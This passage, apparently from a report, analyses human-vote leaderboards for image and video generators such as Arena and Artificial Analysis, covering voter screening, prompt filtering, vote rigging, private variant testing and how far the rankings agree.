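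In their 2024 test with five generators, the trained volunteers had to judge 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs on average. The ranking was the same as with all 2,000, but the score of the strongest generator, Gen2, was imprecise because about three quarters of the skipped comparisons involved it. Even the low end of its confidence interval was above the other four. This method is therefore good for identifying the best generator but less good for measuring its lead.

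Zhang and colleagues predict from simulations with two to four generators that the work will grow almost in proportion to the number of generators, rather than with its square. This is plausible because a new generator only has to be compared with those of similar quality, but the prediction extrapolates a long way from a small experiment.

*K-Sort Arena* reduces the number of votes needed in a different way, by having people judge several outputs at once. Ranking four images gives six pairwise comparisons. K-Sort Arena's scores converged 16.3 times as fast as Elo scores did. But Elo, which updates scores after each vote, is a weak baseline, so the advantage over a Bradley-Terry fit could be smaller.

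### Who votes on the main leaderboards?

Arena, formerly LMArena, is the best-known public arena. Visitors type a prompt, see two outputs from unnamed generators and vote for one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, started with a similar site. According to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, the company's first ranking used more than 45,000 votes, and visitors could see a personal ranking after casting 30 votes.

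Artificial Analysis no longer counts public votes for video. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says visitors can still vote, but only the votes of "validated private evaluators" affect the scores. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* also bases image scores on such evaluators. The site still uses the word "arena", but its evaluations are now closer to those of the recruited panels in earlier sections.

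GenAI-Arena, an academic project, is much smaller, and the generators in its 2024 paper are obsolete. The paper is still useful because it describes the votes in unusual detail.

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis | GenAI-Arena (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors | Screened private evaluators | Visitors |
| Prompts | Written by the voter | Written and reviewed by the company | Written by the voter or drawn from a stored set |
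| Task | Choose between two unnamed outputs | Choose the preferred output, with short hints on what to look for | Left, right, tie or both bad |
| Checks | Filters for repeated prompts, unsuitable prompts, attempts to identify the model and abnormal voters | Minimum viewing time; for video, about one in five comparisons is a quality check | Votes don't count if the model's identity comes out |
| Votes | 3.8 million for images by December 2025; 421,000 for video by May 2026 | Roughly 1,900 to 21,500 per image generator in September 2026 | Over 6,000 in four months |

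The Arena totals come from LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) and, for video, from Arena (2026). Alibaba runs a similar platform, AI Arena. Alibaba also develops image and video generators, so it has an interest in the results.

Artificial Analysis checks the quality of its video votes by including comparisons that have a strong consensus answer. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards all votes from that session. Evaluators can't vote until each video has played for at least eight seconds, and the company adjusts the loudness so that no video wins by being louder.

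These rules should stop most careless voting. But the methodology describes the evaluators only as "a large pool", so outsiders can't check who they are or what training, if any, they received. The company says it takes no payment for listings or favorable results, though its list of capabilities draws on its work with leading AI developers.

### The case for public votes

A public arena is cheap to run and can collect far more votes than any panel in this report. Visitors don't know which generator made which image, and the rankings don't rely on examples chosen by developers.

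In Arena, the voter also wrote the prompt. Someone who asked for "a logo for my bakery" knows what they had in mind, which no recruited rater does. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), only the prompt's author has been able to vote in the video arena since March 2026. The video arena used to run on the chat platform Discord, where members could also vote on prompts they hadn't written.

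The operator can't measure agreement between voters because each prompt usually gets only one vote. Jiang and colleagues defend the quality of the votes they collected with selected examples. In one example, a voter rejected an image of two dogs because the prompt asked for one dog. Such examples show that some voters pay attention, but they don't show how many do.

### Prompts that nobody chose

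People can enter whatever prompts they like in a public arena. When Jiang and colleagues prepared GenAI-Arena's image votes for release, a safety filter kept 1,700 of the 4,300, and 85.6% of the discarded data involved sexual content. If the filter was accurate, about half of all the image votes were on sexual prompts. A company that wants product photographs can learn little from those votes.

Arena found that some of its image prompts asked for something else, such as a résumé, a video or a joke about currency trading. In February 2026 it introduced a language-model filter that removes about 15% of prompts. The best generators then gained points and the weakest lost some.

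Votes on such prompts are probably close to random, and random votes shrink every lead. If a generator wins 60% of votes on sensible prompts, and votes on the other 15% of prompts are random, its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 60.

The mix of sensible prompts also affects the overall ranking. Arena sorted its prompts into seven overlapping categories, from photorealistic and cinematic images (about 43% of prompts) to 3D modeling (about 10%). In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. GPT-Image-1.5 was generally first overall, but Nano Banana Pro did better on 3D. If portraits made up a larger share of prompts, Qwen's overall score would probably rise without any change to the model. Arena now publishes a separate ranking for each category, which solves much of this problem for readers who know which categories they need.

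The mix also changes when the operator changes the rules. Since October 2026, for example, Arena's image leaderboard has included votes from its "Agent Mode".

Artificial Analysis samples prompts evenly from every combination of use case and capability. This keeps the test stable, but it also gives architecture and real estate as much weight as consumer uses such as book covers, although far more people may need one than the other.

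The company replaces some image prompts every month. It flags prompts on which the higher-ranked generator in each vote wins no more often than it would by chance. Most of these are probably prompts that every good generator can handle, but the company could also flag a prompt because lower-ranked generators do surprisingly well on it. Removing that prompt would make votes on the remaining ones agree more with the existing ranking and could exaggerate the gaps between generators.

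### When a leaderboard changed its method

Around June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* was still based on votes from users of its public arena. The September version uses the same reference generator as the current method, so it probably reflects the change to private evaluators. The June page lists the top five generators, and their later results were very different:

| Generator | Rank in June | Points behind GPT Image 2 in June | Rank in September | Points behind GPT Image 2 in September |
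|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1 | – | 3 | – |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 2 | 74 | 9 | 66 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 3 | 74 | 28 | 151 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 4 | 84 | 6 | 47 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 5 | 109 | 48 | 178 |

New releases explain some of the lower ranks, but not the changes in the gaps between models' scores. HiDream's chance of beating Nano Banana 2 fell from 51% in June to 35% in September. Changes this large are very unlikely to be random error, since the September scores have margins of error of about 8 points either way.

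It is hard to say which ranking was better. Public voters may have been careless, or they may have liked HiDream's style more than the evaluators did. The prompts may also have changed, and the current ones emphasize layout, reasoning and lettering. The evaluators see hints about what each prompt tests, which work like a short rubric. The company could separate these causes by asking both groups to vote on the same pairs, with and without the hints.

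### Recognizing a model and rigging the vote

Hiding the names of the generators works only if voters can't guess them. LLM Stats' *Best AI for Image Generation in 2026* (2026), the page of a smaller arena, warns that GPT Image 2 has a "distinctive house style" and that its outputs are recognizable, but it offers no test of this. An arena could easily test it by asking voters to name the generator after they vote and counting how often they are right.

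Recognition would matter most if someone wanted to rig the ranking, and developers care about their position. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) puts the rank in its headline and reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which implies that the new version wins about 61% of votes against it.

In December 2025, the generator in fourth place on Arena's image leaderboard had 5,388 votes. If it was winning half of them, 162 extra votes in its favor would have raised its score by about 10 points. With 37 generators appearing equally often, a cheater would need to judge about 3,000 random comparisons to see it 162 times. That is a lot of work for one person but little for a group or a program.

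Arena removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and discards conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its identity. It also limits how often the most common prompts count. The filter for abnormal voting should catch people who vote arbitrarily. It is less likely to catch a cheater who votes honestly except when a particular generator appears, and no filter can stop a voter from recognizing a style. Private evaluators are a stronger defense because a cheater would have to be hired before they could vote.

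### Testing many versions in private

Developers can submit unreleased models to Arena under a false name. This helps them find problems, but it also lets them try several versions and release the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's text leaderboard, counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

Some of the winner's lead is then luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, a typical figure for the leading models on these leaderboards, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this error, but the developer would still benefit from having picked the version that best suits the arena's visitors. Whether this is a fault depends on how similar those visitors are to the model's eventual users.

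Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes after public release. Early scores can be misleading even when only one variant was tested. In April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* reported that GPT Image 2 led the ranking by over 240 points, the largest gap in its history. A 240-point gap would mean winning 80% of votes against the runner-up. Two weeks after adding the model, Arena revised the model's score to reflect the "full user base", which suggests the first votes had come from a narrower group.

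### Do two leaderboards agree?

The two operators' latest rankings are about two months apart. Arena (2026) gives scores for the art category on November 29, and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives overall scores from late September. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was first on both. The table shows how far behind Sunburst each of the other generators was, and the win chance for Sunburst that the gap implies.

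| Generator | Arena, art: points behind | Sunburst would win | Artificial Analysis: points behind | Sunburst would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 31 | 54% | 6 | 51% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 47 | 57% | 24 | 53% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 89 | 63% | 47 | 57% |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 146 | 70% | 92 | 63% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 164 | 72% | 116 | 66% |
| Muse Image | 169 | 73% | 83 | 62% |
| P-Image | 382 | 90% | 310 | 86% |

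The order is the same except for Muse Image, which is two places higher on Artificial Analysis. This is close agreement for two leaderboards with different voters and prompts. Every gap is larger on Arena, which is more surprising because its voters get no screening or hints. Visitors who wrote the prompt may see more clearly which image matches what they wanted. The difference could also come from the art prompts, or from Artificial Analysis testing the OpenAI models at higher quality settings than at least some of those on Arena.

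Agreement is also good further down the rankings. The Spearman correlation is 0.91 across the 27 generators with matching names and published ranks on both lists. But these include models from 2023 and 2024 that nearly anyone would place below the newest ones, which raises the correlation. There are also large exceptions, such as Microsoft's MAI-Image-1, which ranks 12th of the 27 on Arena and 25th on Artificial Analysis.

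The results for video are similar. On Arena in May 2026, a ByteDance model was first and an Alibaba model was second, 22 points behind. The third model was 85 points behind the first. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around June, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were level at the top, 112 points ahead of the rest. But Google was third on one leaderboard and Kling was third on the other.

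Two quite different methods identify much the same group of leading generators, so a reader can be fairly confident about which group leads. A generator's exact rank, or a lead of 20 or 30 points, is much less certain, even when the operator's margin of error makes it look significant. Those margins account for random variation in the votes but not for the choice of voters and prompts. Artificial Analysis also notes that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat each vote as independent.

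### Small panels and bought votes

A public arena can also be compared with a recruited panel. Parthasarathy and colleagues recruited AI researchers, whose votes produced scores that had a correlation of 0.87 with those from the ImgSys arena. Over a thousand votes from a small and unusual group can therefore roughly reproduce a public ranking. This gives some reason to trust both, although the two groups could share a bias, such as a preference for sharp, colorful images. As with the two leaderboards, the correlation is weak evidence that closely matched generators would be ranked in the same order.

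An evaluator who wants votes from a large crowd without running an arena can pay a company to collect them. Rapidata sells this service and publishes its own image leaderboard. *The Subjective Truth* (2024) describes Rapidata's approach and is based on about two million votes. It argues that image generation, unlike other areas of computer vision, lacked a standard large-scale benchmark, so developers designed their own tests for each new model.

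Buying votes avoids some problems of a public arena. The evaluator chooses the prompts, can show the same pair to many people, and doesn't have to wait for visitors to become curious about a new model. But paid voters did not write the prompts and have no personal use for the images, so they have less reason to look closely.

Voters also usually answer a very short question. Rapidata asks "Which image looks better overall?" for its preference ranking and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. With this wording, a beautiful image that doesn't match the prompt can easily win, however many people vote.
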